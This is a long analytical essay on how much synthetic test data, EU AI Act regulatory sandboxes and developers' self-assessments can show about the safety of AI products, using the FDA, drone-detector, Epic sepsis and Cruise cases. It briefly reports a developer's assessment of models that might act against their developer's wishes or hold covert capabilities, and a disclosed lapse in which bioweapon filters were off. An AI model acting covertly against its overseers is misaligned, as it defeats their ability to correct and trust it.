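*Beyond Fidelity*, by Kahaki, Webber and colleagues at the FDA (2026), gives an example of how the number of synthetic images can make a test look more thorough than it is. The paper describes a trial of software that measures the quality of synthetic medical images. One set had 160 images of stained tissue, but the generator had drawn them from the cell outlines in 16 real images, ten from each. The set therefore has only 16 arrangements of cells, and a system that misreads one arrangement could fail on ten images at once.

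With rendering, a designer can add a rare case without any recorded example, but the variety of cases depends on what the designer thought of. Kahaki and colleagues also examined 1,000 synthetic head scans, all based on one detailed digital head with varied arteries. They compared average brightness around the arteries with that in 1,800 real scans. The synthetic scans covered only a narrow part of the real scans' wide range, with a similarity score of 0.032, where 1 would be a perfect match. Brightness is a crude measure, and some of the mismatch may come from the simulated scanner rather than the anatomy.

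A set of realistic images can still have gaps of this kind. In *Clinically-guided Data Synthesis for Laryngeal Lesion Detection* (2025), throat specialists tried to tell generated images from real ones and scored 0.507, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. The score shows that individual images looked realistic, but it doesn't show whether the set included every kind of lesion.

### A detector that scores 99 percent

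A small invented example shows how much a gap can matter. A generator makes 10,000 images of pedestrians, all of them on foot. A detector finds 9,900, which is 99 percent, and with so many images the margin of error is only about 0.2 points. On real streets, 2 percent of pedestrians use wheelchairs, and the detector misses every one of them. If it handles real people on foot as well as synthetic ones, its true miss rate is

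0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 100% = 2.98%,

about three times the rate in the test. Two-thirds of the people it misses are in wheelchairs.

Suppose a second detector finds only 98 percent of the synthetic pedestrians but 90 percent of real wheelchair users. Its true miss rate is 0.98 × 2% + 0.02 × 10%, or 2.16 percent. This is lower than the first detector's true miss rate, even though the second detector scores worse on the synthetic test.

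Testing on more synthetic images would narrow the margin of error around the 99 percent detection rate but would not change the rate itself. The detector might miss every pedestrian of the kinds absent from the test. To claim a true miss rate below 1.5 percent, the developer would therefore need observations of real streets showing that these kinds together make up less than about 0.5 percent of pedestrians.

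A test on 500 real pedestrians would expose this particular fault, because about ten of them would be wheelchair users and testers would notice that the detector missed all ten. But if the detector failed only on a kind of pedestrian who makes up one in 100,000, a real sample of 500 would almost certainly not reveal the problem either.

### When the system and its test share a mistake

Besides being weak in the same place, the generator and the detector can make the same error, and the test then counts wrong behaviour as right.

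A test on synthetic data can mislead when the training data came from the same generator. If the generator leaves a faint bright edge around every person it adds to a street scene, a detector trained on these images can learn to look for the edge. It will then do well on any test from that generator but may miss real people, who have no such edge. SMIRK's detector was open to this problem because its training and test images came from one simulator. Systems also learn misleading cues from real data, like the one that recognised bears by the snow behind them. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices gives the example of a ruler that appears in some photographs of melanoma, a skin cancer.

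Shared source data can have the same effect even if the generator and the system are quite different programs. If a hospital's doctors often overlooked a heart condition in women, a diagnostic system trained on the hospital's records will overlook it too. A generator trained on the same records will produce synthetic records in which women with the condition are labelled "healthy", so the test will count the system's missed diagnoses as correct.

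A low score on a synthetic test is therefore more reliable than a high one, at least when the system and the test have much in common. If they have nothing in common, the score can also be too low, because oddities in the synthetic images cause errors that would not occur in use.

### The same models on synthetic and real images

The direct way to check a synthetic test is to score several models on both synthetic and real data. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) examines whether the two sets of scores rise and fall together, how far apart they are on average, and whether they rank the models in the same order. It treats matching the ranking as the minimum requirement for a synthetic test.

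Zhi and colleagues ran two such checks on drone images. In the first, they tested four vision systems that take written instructions on what to look for, using the 76 real images of road debris and 200 synthetic ones. None of the images played any part in training or adjusting the systems. The shares of debris found in this table follow from the published counts:

| System | F1, real | F1, synthetic | Debris found, real | Debris found, synthetic | False alarms per image, real | False alarms per image, synthetic |
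|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.742 | 0.667 | 62% | 61% | 0.26 | 1.22 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.542 | 0.443 | 48% | 42% | 1.55 | 2.66 |
| LocateAnything-3B | 0.518 | 0.395 | 37% | 36% | 0.38 | 2.51 |
| Rex-Omni | 0.467 | 0.262 | 41% | 43% | 1.91 | 10.24 |

The F1 scores ranked the four systems in the same order on real and synthetic images. When the team resampled the images 10,000 times, Gemini always came first, but the other three were too close to rank with confidence. All four scores were lower on synthetic images, almost entirely because of false alarms. The share of debris found changed by at most six percentage points. The synthetic images therefore gave a fair estimate of how much debris the systems would miss, but badly overstated how often they would raise false alarms.

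Google makes both Gemini and the generator that produced the synthetic debris. Gemini's score fell by 10 percent on the synthetic images, while the other models' scores fell by 18 to 44 percent. Gemini's smaller drop could be due to shared training, or to Gemini being a better model. Shared training doesn't explain why Gemini ranked first, since it also led on real images, by 0.2.

The second check went differently. Four detectors that had learned from VisDrone, a public collection of drone photographs, faced 1,610 real VisDrone images and 446 synthetic ones from another generator. The scores are average precision, from 0 to 100, which rewards finding objects, avoiding false alarms and placing the boxes accurately:

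| Detector | Score, real | Score, synthetic | Rank, real | Rank, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 20.45 | 26.37 | 1 | 4 |
| RF-DETR | 19.13 | 39.12 | 2 | 1 |
| YOLO11m | 18.99 | 31.37 | 3 | 2 |
| YOLOv8m | 18.25 | 31.23 | 4 | 3 |

This time every detector did better on synthetic images than on real ones, and the detector that did best on real images came last on synthetic ones. The reversal is less dramatic than it looks, because the real scores lie within 2.2 points of one another and Zhi and colleagues give no margins of error for this comparison. The synthetic images also showed different situations from the real ones, such as fires, illegal parking and water rescues, and real photographs of those situations might have changed the order as well. But a buyer who had only the synthetic scores would have seen a 13-point spread between the detectors and had no reason to doubt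 it.

On average, the synthetic and real scores differed by 12.6 points in the first check (with F1 on a scale of 100) and 12.8 in the second. The two checks used different measures, so the match is partly a coincidence, but it shows that the size of the gap doesn't reliably indicate whether synthetic and real data give the same ranking. A fixed correction couldn't repair the scores either, because one synthetic test was too hard and the other too easy.

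The team then compared the synthetic images from the second check with 194 real images of the same five situations. People appeared in 81 percent of the real illegal-parking images and in none of the synthetic ones. The team classed the smallest quarter of real objects in each situation as small, but only 0.35 percent of objects in the synthetic water-rescue images were that small. A swimmer far from the drone is a small object, and probably the hardest one to find, so testing a rescue drone on these images would show very little about how well it finds distant swimmers. Zhi and colleagues do not claim that these gaps caused the change in ranking.

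Some uses of synthetic data need only relative results. *Digitally Prototype Your Eye Tracker* (2025) uses artificial eye images to predict the performance of eye-tracking hardware. Errors in the all-synthetic experiments were closely correlated with errors in the all-real ones. A designer choosing between two camera arrangements only has to know which is better, so the synthetic and real errors don't have to be equal. A safety claim usually includes a rate, so correlation alone isn't enough to support it.

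### The medical evidence

A medical equivalent of the drone study would score several diagnostic models on both synthetic and real patients. Recent medical work has addressed the question in two ways, but neither quite does this.

*Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026) reverses the experiment by training models only on synthetic images from Nano Banana, a general-purpose generator, and testing them on real ones. Each result is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The results were 0.877 for pneumonia on chest X-rays, 0.963 for retinal detachment and 0.711 for kidney stones, comparable to those of models trained on real images.

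These are good results, and they show that the generated images carry many of the signs of disease. But Zhi and colleagues warn that useful training data are not necessarily valid test data. A test on real patients can reveal the damage when a kind of case is missing from the training images, but a test on synthetic images can't show how a model handles cases those images leave out. A model can also rank patients correctly and still give inaccurate probabilities. The models trained on synthetic images were not consistently better calibrated than the others, meaning that a stated risk of 20 percent did not match the actual frequency any more reliably.

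Kahaki and colleagues instead compare the images themselves. They measured how far the range of images in two synthetic mammogram sets overlapped with that of real mammograms from American patients, where 1 is complete overlap. The set from a generator trained on Swedish data scored 0.76, and the set from one trained on Vietnamese data scored 0.41. The generators were of different types, so the country may not be the reason. It is not yet known how much an overlap of 0.41 would distort a diagnostic model's score, because the team is still studying how its quality measures relate to model performance. For the same reason, the team sets no pass mark and leaves the decision to experts who know the intended use.

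### What regulators accept

The FDA's draft guidance says a company that submits synthetic test data should explain comprehensively how it made the data and why they suit the purpose. The guidance neither bans such data nor lists uses the agency will accept. The general rules for test data may be harder to satisfy. The FDA wants test data to represent the intended patients and be independent of the training data, and says the two sets should generally come from different clinical sites. A company would have trouble meeting that last condition with synthetic patients modelled on the training hospital's records, however many it generated.

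The draft is not binding. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that finishing it is among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. The FDA also has its own synthetic datasets, but its *Regulatory Science Tools Catalog* states that the agency has not evaluated whether its tools are suitable for any specific use. A company that wants to rely on one can ask for feedback before submitting. M-SYNTH is intended for comparing AI tools with each other, a less demanding use of the images than estimating how often a tool misses a cancer.

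The report by Reich and colleagues comes from an expert group convened by Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The report covers tables of patient data, not images, and is not official guidance. The group accepts synthetic data for several purposes, including comparing models under standard conditions, testing rare or extreme cases, and filling gaps where some patients are underrepresented. It describes four levels of reliance, from adding synthetic data to an already large real dataset up to depending mainly on synthetic data with no further real evidence. The riskier the device, the less a company should generally rely on synthetic data, and in most cases it should not use purely synthetic evidence without a very strong justification.

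The group also asks how the generator differs from the model under test and whether the datasets are independent enough. These are the right questions about shared error, but the group leaves them for the manufacturer to reflect on and sets no threshold for independence. A manufacturer that has missed a shared flaw will probably answer in good faith but incorrectly.

### The best case for synthetic data alone

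Defenders of synthetic-only testing can point out that the alternative is often no test at all. A developer with a new idea has no fleet or hospital partners to supply real data, and collecting it for every prototype would waste effort on those that fail. The road-debris comparison supports using synthetic data to choose among early prototypes, since testing on synthetic images identified the right system. Later tests on real data can correct a wrong early choice.

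Synthetic data are also good for finding faults. A tester can change one detail of an image, such as a patient's skin tone or the ruler beside a mole, and see whether the system's answer changes. Real photographs rarely come in pairs that differ in only one respect. If someone has checked that the edit changed nothing else, a changed answer shows that the system depends on that detail. The tester can learn this without estimating how common the detail is.

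The argument for synthetic data is strongest for cases that would be unethical to stage, such as sending a child into traffic to test a camera, or X-raying the same woman at five doses to see when the software starts missing tumours. The synthetic mammograms in M-SYNTH cover several exposure levels, and the position of every lesion is known. If a system fails on such images and experts find them plausible, the developer has good reason to hold it back without waiting for it to fail on a real patient. A pass gives some evidence about a case that would otherwise have none, but only about the case as that generator simulates it.

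Evidence from synthetic data alone can reasonably support a first, cautious release of a low-risk product. Reich and colleagues allow regulators to accept some gaps before sale if the manufacturer collects real data afterwards, and suggest collecting it throughout the five years until recertification. For a device that can kill, this would expose patients to failures in cases the generator omitted.

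## What does a regulatory sandbox prove?

Before release, a developer can collect data on real use only by exposing real people to an unproven product. A regulatory sandbox limits that exposure by putting the trial under a regulator's supervision for a limited time. The outcome often proves only that the company took part and carried out certain activities, though it can easily be mistaken for an official finding that the product is safe. Whether it is also evidence of safety depends on which tests the company ran, and the law leaves that choice largely to the company and the regulator.

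### An idea from finance

The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016. New firms needed a licence to serve customers, but it was hard to show that a product deserved a licence before any customers had used it. In the sandbox, a firm could serve a small number of real customers under a restricted licence while the regulator watched. If a payment app lost customers' money, the firm could pay them back.

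Governments have since copied the idea in other fields, including AI. A company can repay lost money, but even a small trial of safety-critical AI can do permanent harm, such as an undiagnosed stroke or a collision.

A sandbox may offer legal guidance, relaxed rules or a test site. Suppose a company has software that looks for strokes on brain scans. The company would learn from the guidance which laws apply and what documents it needs. Relaxed rules might let it use the software in a hospital before certification. A test site would provide scans, patients and staff to try the software with.

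Many sandboxes offer only guidance. Guidance can make a product safer, for instance if the regulator points out a hazard the company had overlooked, but it produces no test results or observations of the product in operation.

### The EU scheme from application to exit

The European Union regulates AI sandboxes through its AI Act, a 2024 law that places stricter duties on riskier systems. Each member state must have at least one national AI sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027, either its own or one it shares with other countries. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the deadline by a year.

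The same regulation allows the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps enforce the Act, to open a sandbox for the whole Union. Little safety-critical AI is likely to enter it, because it is for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and for systems in very large online platforms and search engines. The first group excludes medical devices, other regulated products and critical infrastructure. The company with the stroke software would therefore need a national sandbox.

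The developer would start by applying, perhaps together with a hospital. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 58*, an annotated copy of the relevant part of the Act, sandboxes must be open to any developer that meets published criteria. The authority must tell applicants its decision within three months, and small companies normally pay nothing.

The company and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan, which sets out the objectives, conditions, timetable and method. The plan largely determines whether the sandbox will produce any safety evidence. The Act sets no minimum number of trials or pass mark. It allows tests in real-world conditions but does not require them. If the company wants to try its software on hospital patients, the plan must also cover that trial, and the authority must agree on specific safeguards with the company.

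Article 57 sets out the rest of the procedure, and ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* gives the amended wording. The authority guides and supervises the work to help identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to establish whether the measures against them are effective. If the software processes personal data, as the stroke software would, the data protection authority helps supervise.

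The company must adequately mitigate any significant risk that emerges. If it cannot, the authority can suspend the tests or the company's participation, temporarily or permanently, and must inform the AI Office. The authority also keeps its ordinary powers. Under the Act, authorities must use their discretion to support innovation, but the Act's requirements still apply in the sandbox.

If the company keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, no authority may fine it for breaching the Act. This protection extends to other laws if the authorities responsible for them took an active part in the supervision and gave guidance. The company remains liable for damage to third parties, so an injured patient could still sue.

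For now, this protection is less useful than it sounds, because companies have few high-risk AI duties to breach. The rules for high-risk AI start to apply in December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the implementation timeline in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026.

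### What the exit report is worth

When the work ends, the authority must write an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. If the company asks, the authority must also provide written proof of the activities that were successfully carried out.

The company can use both documents in its conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements before sale. It can also show them to market surveillance authorities, the national agencies that police products on the market. Both these authorities and notified bodies, which are organisations that governments designate to assess products, must take the documents "positively into account". The stated aim is to speed up conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent".

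A favourable sandbox exit report does not establish compliance, so an assessor who has read one can still find that the product fails a requirement. Harmonised standards, which are technical standards published in the EU's Official Journal, have a stronger legal effect. If a system conforms to one, the law presumes that it meets the corresponding requirements. The European Parliamentary Research Service found that only one such standard for high-risk AI had appeared by October 2026, and it covers quality management.

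The word "successfully" in the written proof describes the activities, not the product. If the stroke software missed a third of all strokes in a trial that otherwise went to plan, the company would still have successfully carried out the trial. The exit report should record the misses, but someone who saw only the written proof would not learn of them.

The Act does not explain what it means to take a bad exit report positively into account. Its drafters presumably wanted participation, but not a failed trial, to count in a company's favour. In any case, the company decides whether to rely on the report. The Commission and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which coordinates national authorities, can see a report only if the company agrees. A report can be published only if both the company and the authority agree.

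If companies agree to publication mainly when the results are good, the published reports will make products that went through sandboxes look safer than they are. National authorities must also publish annual reports that cover incidents and lessons, which should help. But they can publish an abstract instead of the full report, and a summary of a whole sandbox may not show how any one product performed.

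### Testing without a sandbox

The AI Act also lets companies test high-risk systems in real-world conditions without joining a sandbox. The Act defines this testing's purpose as gathering reliable data and checking whether the system meets the Act's requirements. That purpose is closer to a safety test than the sandboxes' official objectives, which are legal certainty, shared good practice, innovation, regulatory learning and faster access to the market.

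Until 2026 this route was open only for the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes policing and border control. The amending regulation extended it to medical devices and some other regulated products. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 60*, the company must register the test and send the market surveillance authority a plan covering the method, places, people involved, duration and monitoring. The test may last up to six months, and the company can extend it once by another six months if it notifies the authority beforehand.

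The authority has to approve the plan, but if it does not reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules this out. This is a weak check for a product that can kill people, because an understaffed authority could approve a badly designed trial without reading the plan.

The other safeguards are stronger. The European Commission's *Recital 141* justifies them by the possible consequences of testing for individuals. Participants must give informed consent. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions*, qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. Article 61, also on the law firm's site, gives people the right to refuse or to withdraw at any time, without giving a reason or being disadvantaged. The company must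 also explain how they can request that an output be reversed or disregarded.

The amending regulation created a separate Article 60a for vehicles, aircraft and other products that have their own safety laws. Member states may choose whether to allow tests under it, and those that do must first notify the Commission of their rules. The article keeps the requirements for consent, qualified oversight and a time limit, but omits the condition that outputs must be reversible. A collision cannot be reversed, unlike a false stroke alarm, which a doctor can disregard. The article also requires the authority and the company to agree on the test plan, so the 30-day rule does not carry over. The consent requirement covers people who take part in a test, so it is unclear whether it applies to someone who crosses the road in front of a test car.

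| | National sandbox | Article 60 | Article 60a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Innovative AI systems that meet the entry criteria | Listed high-risk uses and products such as medical devices | Products such as vehicles and aircraft |
| Test plan | Company and authority agree on it | Authority approves it, and silence can count as approval | Company and authority agree on it |
| Time limit | Depends on the project, with extensions | Six months, plus six | Six months, plus six |
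| Reversible outputs | Depends on the agreed safeguards | Required | Not required |
| Exit report from the authority | Yes | No | No |

### Common rules, still unfinished

The Act requires the Commission to adopt detailed common rules for sandboxes, including how to select companies, monitor their work and write exit reports. The European Commission published a draft, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), in December 2025 and invited comments until January. The draft is marked as neither adopted nor endorsed. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), the Commission had not adopted the rules by 1 April, and no final version appears to have followed. In July the amending regulation also required the rules to cover governance and the role of data protection authorities.

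The delay matters because Article 58 also requires the common rules to give sandbox participation the same legal effect throughout the EU. An exit report from a country with too few officials would then count as much as one from a country with a well-equipped test laboratory. The European Parliamentary Research Service raises the concern that national resources are uneven and that companies may choose laxer sandboxes.

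Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, identifies three challenges for member states: building capacity, coordinating with each other, and attracting companies. Efforts to attract companies could make the evidence worse. Participation is voluntary, so companies may go elsewhere if an authority insists on demanding tests, especially if an easier sandbox offers the same legal benefits.

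On 4 December 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed a recommendation on regulatory sandboxes in general. *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the recommendation asks countries to set clear conditions for taking part, including who is liable and how a product moves to the market afterwards. The recommendation also calls for procedures to stop experiments that fail or could cause harm, and encourages cross-border sandboxes.

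The recommendation does not change the AI Act. The Commission had proposed it on 9 September, and Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU law, describes the proposal as a framework for areas that EU legislation does not yet cover. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up, although it looks like modest, non-binding coordination. Its call for joint guidance on how to evaluate sandboxes may be the most useful part for safety evidence. Without a common way to evaluate them, it is hard to tell whether a sandbox made its products safer or only brought them to market sooner.

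### What sandboxes have produced so far

Spain was the first EU country to set up an AI regulatory sandbox. It opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk AI systems, and the European Parliamentary Research Service considers it the most advanced. In December 2025 the Spanish AI supervisory agency, AESIA, drew on this experience to publish guidelines on complying with the AI Act.

The guidelines are useful to companies that never entered the sandbox, and they show that a small pilot can help a regulator explain its rules. They do not record how safely the 12 systems performed. A company that follows them may produce better documents and run better tests, but it still has to obtain its own results.

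Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, runs a sandbox for medical AI called the AI Airlock. In December 2024 it announced five technologies for the pilot. One predicts which patients with chronic lung disease are likely to get worse, another drafts the summary of a radiology report, and a third answers clinicians' questions from medical guidelines. The fourth helps doctors plan cancer care, and the fifth monitors the performance of AI tools already in use.

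The pilot was mainly meant to find where medical device rules fit AI badly. For example, software that writes text can invent a finding, and a regulator has to decide how a manufacturer should test for that. Five products are enough to reveal such a problem, but they differ too much for anyone to pool their results into a failure rate. Taking part did not amount to approval.

The British government went further in October 2025, when it proposed an AI Growth Lab in which companies could test AI products while the government temporarily relaxed or changed particular rules. It invited evidence on the idea until January 2026, and at that point the Growth Lab had run no trials. Relaxing a rule can make a test possible, but the regulator then has to decide which other safeguard will replace it during the trial.

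### Can a sandbox trial support a safety claim?

Suppose the stroke software gets a proper hospital trial. Over six months it examines 800 scans and misses six of the 40 that show a stroke. A radiologist also reads every scan, so all six patients receive treatment and nobody comes to harm. The authority could truthfully write in the exit report that the trial ended without injury.

The trial is informative, but it does not show that the software is safe. The software missed six of 40 strokes, or 15 percent, and with so few strokes the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 29 percent. If the hospital can tolerate a miss rate of at most 10 percent, the trial does not establish whether the software is good enough. No one was injured, mostly because of the radiologist's work. If a busy hospital later used the software to decide which scans to read first, patients like the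 six whose strokes it missed might wait for hours.

The safeguards that make a trial ethical also make it less like ordinary use. If someone can always override the system, the trial does not show what happens when nobody does. Requiring consent also affects who takes part. People with severe strokes often cannot speak or understand an explanation, so unless a representative can quickly consent for them, the trial will include mostly milder cases. Severe strokes may be easier to see on a scan than mild ones, or may differ in other ways, so the trial could overestimate or underestimate the system's miss rate.

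Short trials can also miss whole seasons. A driving system in supervised trials from April to September may encounter no ice, and a system that reads chest X-rays may be tested on few winter infections. A longer trial would help, but the trial can be extended only if the company wants that.

Selection also makes it hard to judge the sandbox itself. Suppose 60 companies apply, 40 of them well prepared, and the regulator accepts 12 of those 40. If all 12 later pass their conformity assessments, that doesn't show the sandbox helped, because the 28 well-prepared companies it turned away might have passed too. To measure the sandbox's contribution, the regulator could choose at random among suitable applicants and follow both groups, although with groups of 12 and 28, only a very large difference would be detectable.

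Results are hard to compare because there is no common test method, and each company and authority can currently agree on their own definitions. One authority might count every missed stroke as a failure, while another counts only those that a doctor also missed. The same software would look much better under the second definition. Under the Act, sandboxes are meant to help develop tools for measuring accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and more harmonised standards could eventually provide shared definitions.

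The regulator's double role is harder to fix. The authority that runs a sandbox may also be the market surveillance authority that later polices the product. It helps design the tests, advises the company and writes the exit report, and must then take that report positively into account. If it forgot to ask for scans from older machines, it couldn't criticise the company for leaving them out without criticising its own plan. The protection from fines makes enforcement harder still, because the company can say it followed official guidance.

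Having separate staff for advice and enforcement would reduce this conflict, as would having an independent notified body assess the product afterwards, but neither would remove it completely. A notified body has only the evidence that the trial produced, and not every manufacturer of a product containing high-risk AI has to use one.

Supporters of sandboxes can reply that most of these faults also affect trials that companies run alone, and that a supervised trial is better than an unsupervised one. This is a fair but limited defence. Without a regulator's involvement, a company might never persuade a hospital to try uncertified software. The regulator also gets a close view of a commercial system before release, which academic researchers rarely get.

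Agreeing on a plan beforehand is also useful. If the company has committed to counting every missed stroke, it cannot decide after the trial that six were too faint to count. An outside reader may notice, while the plan can still be changed, that it includes only one hospital or one make of scanner. The company also has less reason to hide a fault from an authority that has agreed not to fine it, though it could still be sued.

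Like simulation and synthetic data, a sandbox is most useful for finding faults. If the trial shows that the software fails on scans from older machines, the company can fix it or exclude those machines from the operating conditions. Regulators can learn from these faults too. The AI Act requires national authorities to recommend changes to the rules in their annual reports where relevant, so a problem with one product can lead to a requirement for all similar ones.

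An exit report could support a claim about how safe the product is only if it gave more detail than the Act requires. For the stroke software, it would need to state the exact version, the number and kinds of patients, the definition of a miss that was set in advance, and how often the radiologist corrected the result. It would also need to list the patients who refused or could not consent, since the software may perform differently on them. With this information, a notified body could judge how far the result applies to another hospital and ask for further tests where it does not.

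## How far can a developer's own safety assessment be trusted?

Much of the evidence in even a detailed sandbox exit report would come from the developer, and most AI products never enter a sandbox. Buyers, regulators and passengers therefore depend largely on the developer's own judgement that a product is safe. That judgement tends to be reliable about how the system works and which faults the company has already found, but much less reliable about how well the system performs and how often it fails. Outsiders have uncovered serious errors mostly by obtaining the underlying data, and seldom by reading the published assessment closely.

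### Contents of an assessment, and who checks it

Most self-assessments describe the system and its operating conditions, list what could go wrong, report test results, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A long recent example is the *Risk Report* (2026), published in August by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Its section on models that might act against their developer's wishes makes eight numbered claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It argues for each claim, then gives limitations and an overall verdict, much like a safety case. The section also includes a review by Claude, which is not independent of Anthropic.

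Outside checking ranges from nothing to close inspection:

- No check: the company keeps the assessment in its own files.
- A published report: anyone can criticise the reasoning, but the company decides which results readers see.
- A regulator's audit: officials can demand records that the company did not volunteer, usually to compare them with legal requirements.
- An independent assessor with access: the assessor examines internal data, questions staff and may run new tests.

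American driverless-car developers mostly publish reports on their own safety. In *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* (2017), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, invited them to write voluntary self-assessments on twelve topics, including operating conditions, cybersecurity and validation methods. NHTSA does not approve these documents, and its guidance sets no pass mark, so a developer can cover all twelve topics by describing its procedures without giving any failure rates.

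The guidance suggests several ways for a car to reach a safe state after a crash, including cutting power to the wheels and moving off the road. If somebody is trapped under the car, cutting power could save them, but moving the car could kill them. A company could truthfully write in its self-assessment that its cars pull over after a crash, without saying whether they check for a person underneath.

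### Self-assessment in EU law

In the EU, a developer's own assessment can be enough to put a high-risk AI system on the market. The AI Act calls this procedure internal control, and Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* lists its steps. The provider, usually the developer, verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation to decide whether the AI system meets the requirements, and checks that the development process matches the documentation. If satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. No outsider has to review the documentation before the sale, though authorities can demand it later and fine a provider that misleads them.

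The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out who may use this procedure. The main groups are as follows:

| High-risk system | Who judges compliance |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| Other listed uses, including critical infrastructure and the ranking of emergency calls | The provider |
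| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own safety law names, which for riskier medical devices includes a notified body |

Whether a system needs outside assessment is only loosely related to how much danger it poses to life. Software that reads brain scans for strokes would need assessment by a notified body, but a safety component in a gas supply network would not, even though its failure could cause an explosion. A face recognition system may need it, although its errors are more likely to violate someone's rights than to injure them. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other listed uses, but it must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

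The amendments of July 2026 kept the Act's overall structure, according to the law firm Cooley, but moved AI in machinery out of most of the high-risk rules and into the EU's machinery regulation. They also kept a check on an earlier self-assessment, in which a provider decides that its system falls outside the high-risk category, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Such providers must still register in an EU database. The Commission had proposed ending this requirement, but the legislators refused. Without registration, authorities might not know that the system exists.

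A substantial modification after the first sale requires a new conformity assessment. But if a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. The provider is the first to judge whether a retrained model has stayed within that plan.

### What a developer knows

The first argument for self-assessment is that the developer knows the system better than an outsider does. The developer knows why its engineers chose each component, holds the full test records, including those of abandoned designs, and sees every version. If a company retrains its model weekly, an assessor who visits once a year examines one version in 52. An outsider also needs months to learn what the engineers already know, and a shortage of qualified assessors could delay a useful safety fix.

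Developers sometimes disclose problems that nobody else could have found. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a lapse that the company itself disclosed. An assessment that reports no such lapse is not necessarily more reassuring, since the developer may have looked less hard or left more out.

Defenders also point out that a developer is liable for the harm its product does. Liability gives the developer a reason to be careful, but only to the extent that victims can trace their injuries to the product. Someone hit by a driverless car can easily make that connection, but the family of a patient who dies after a hospital's software fails to raise an alarm may never learn that the software was running.

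### Epic's sepsis model

The best-known example of a developer's figures failing an outside test comes from hospital software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that patients are more likely to survive if treated early. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records software to many American hospitals, offered them a model that repeatedly calculates each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic reported that the model scored 0.76 to 0.83 at ranking patients with sepsis above those without it, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

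Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured 0.63. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays. With the alarm threshold at a level within Epic's recommended range, the results were:

- The model raised an alarm in 6,971 stays, and only 843 of these (12 percent) involved sepsis.
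- It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67 percent).
- It caught 183 sepsis patients whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics, which is 7 percent of all the sepsis cases.

The last figure is probably the most useful to a hospital, because an alarm adds little if the doctors have already acted.

Differences in method could explain Epic's higher figures without any fabrication. The same model reached 0.72 to 0.76 on the same patients when the Michigan team scored individual predictions over the next 4 to 24 hours instead of whole hospital stays. Epic had also used a different definition of sepsis, and one of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. A risk score that rises after a doctor has begun treatment makes the model look accurate because it matches the doctor's judgment, but it gives no advance warning.

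Michigan researchers later measured this effect in 77,582 hospital stays between 2018 and 2020 (Kamran et al., 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*). The model scored 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When the researchers also excluded predictions made after doctors had started tests or treatment suggesting they suspected sepsis, the score fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

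Both studies used patients from one hospital system, and Epic objected that the first had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. But the medical news outlet STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had since adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders, and started advising hospitals to train it on their own patients. The Michigan results therefore do not show how accurate the revised model is. Local training should help, but it gives each hospital a slightly different model, so Epic's general figures are a weaker guide to any one of them and each hospital has to validate its own.

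From January 2025, a US federal rule required makers of certified health records software to tell hospitals how they had validated the predictive models they supplied. In December 2025, the health department proposed dropping that requirement.

### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, already knew the most important fact in its case: its driverless taxi had dragged a pedestrian. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit the pedestrian and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi started to pull over, dragging her about six metres at up to 12 km/h. She survived with serious injuries.

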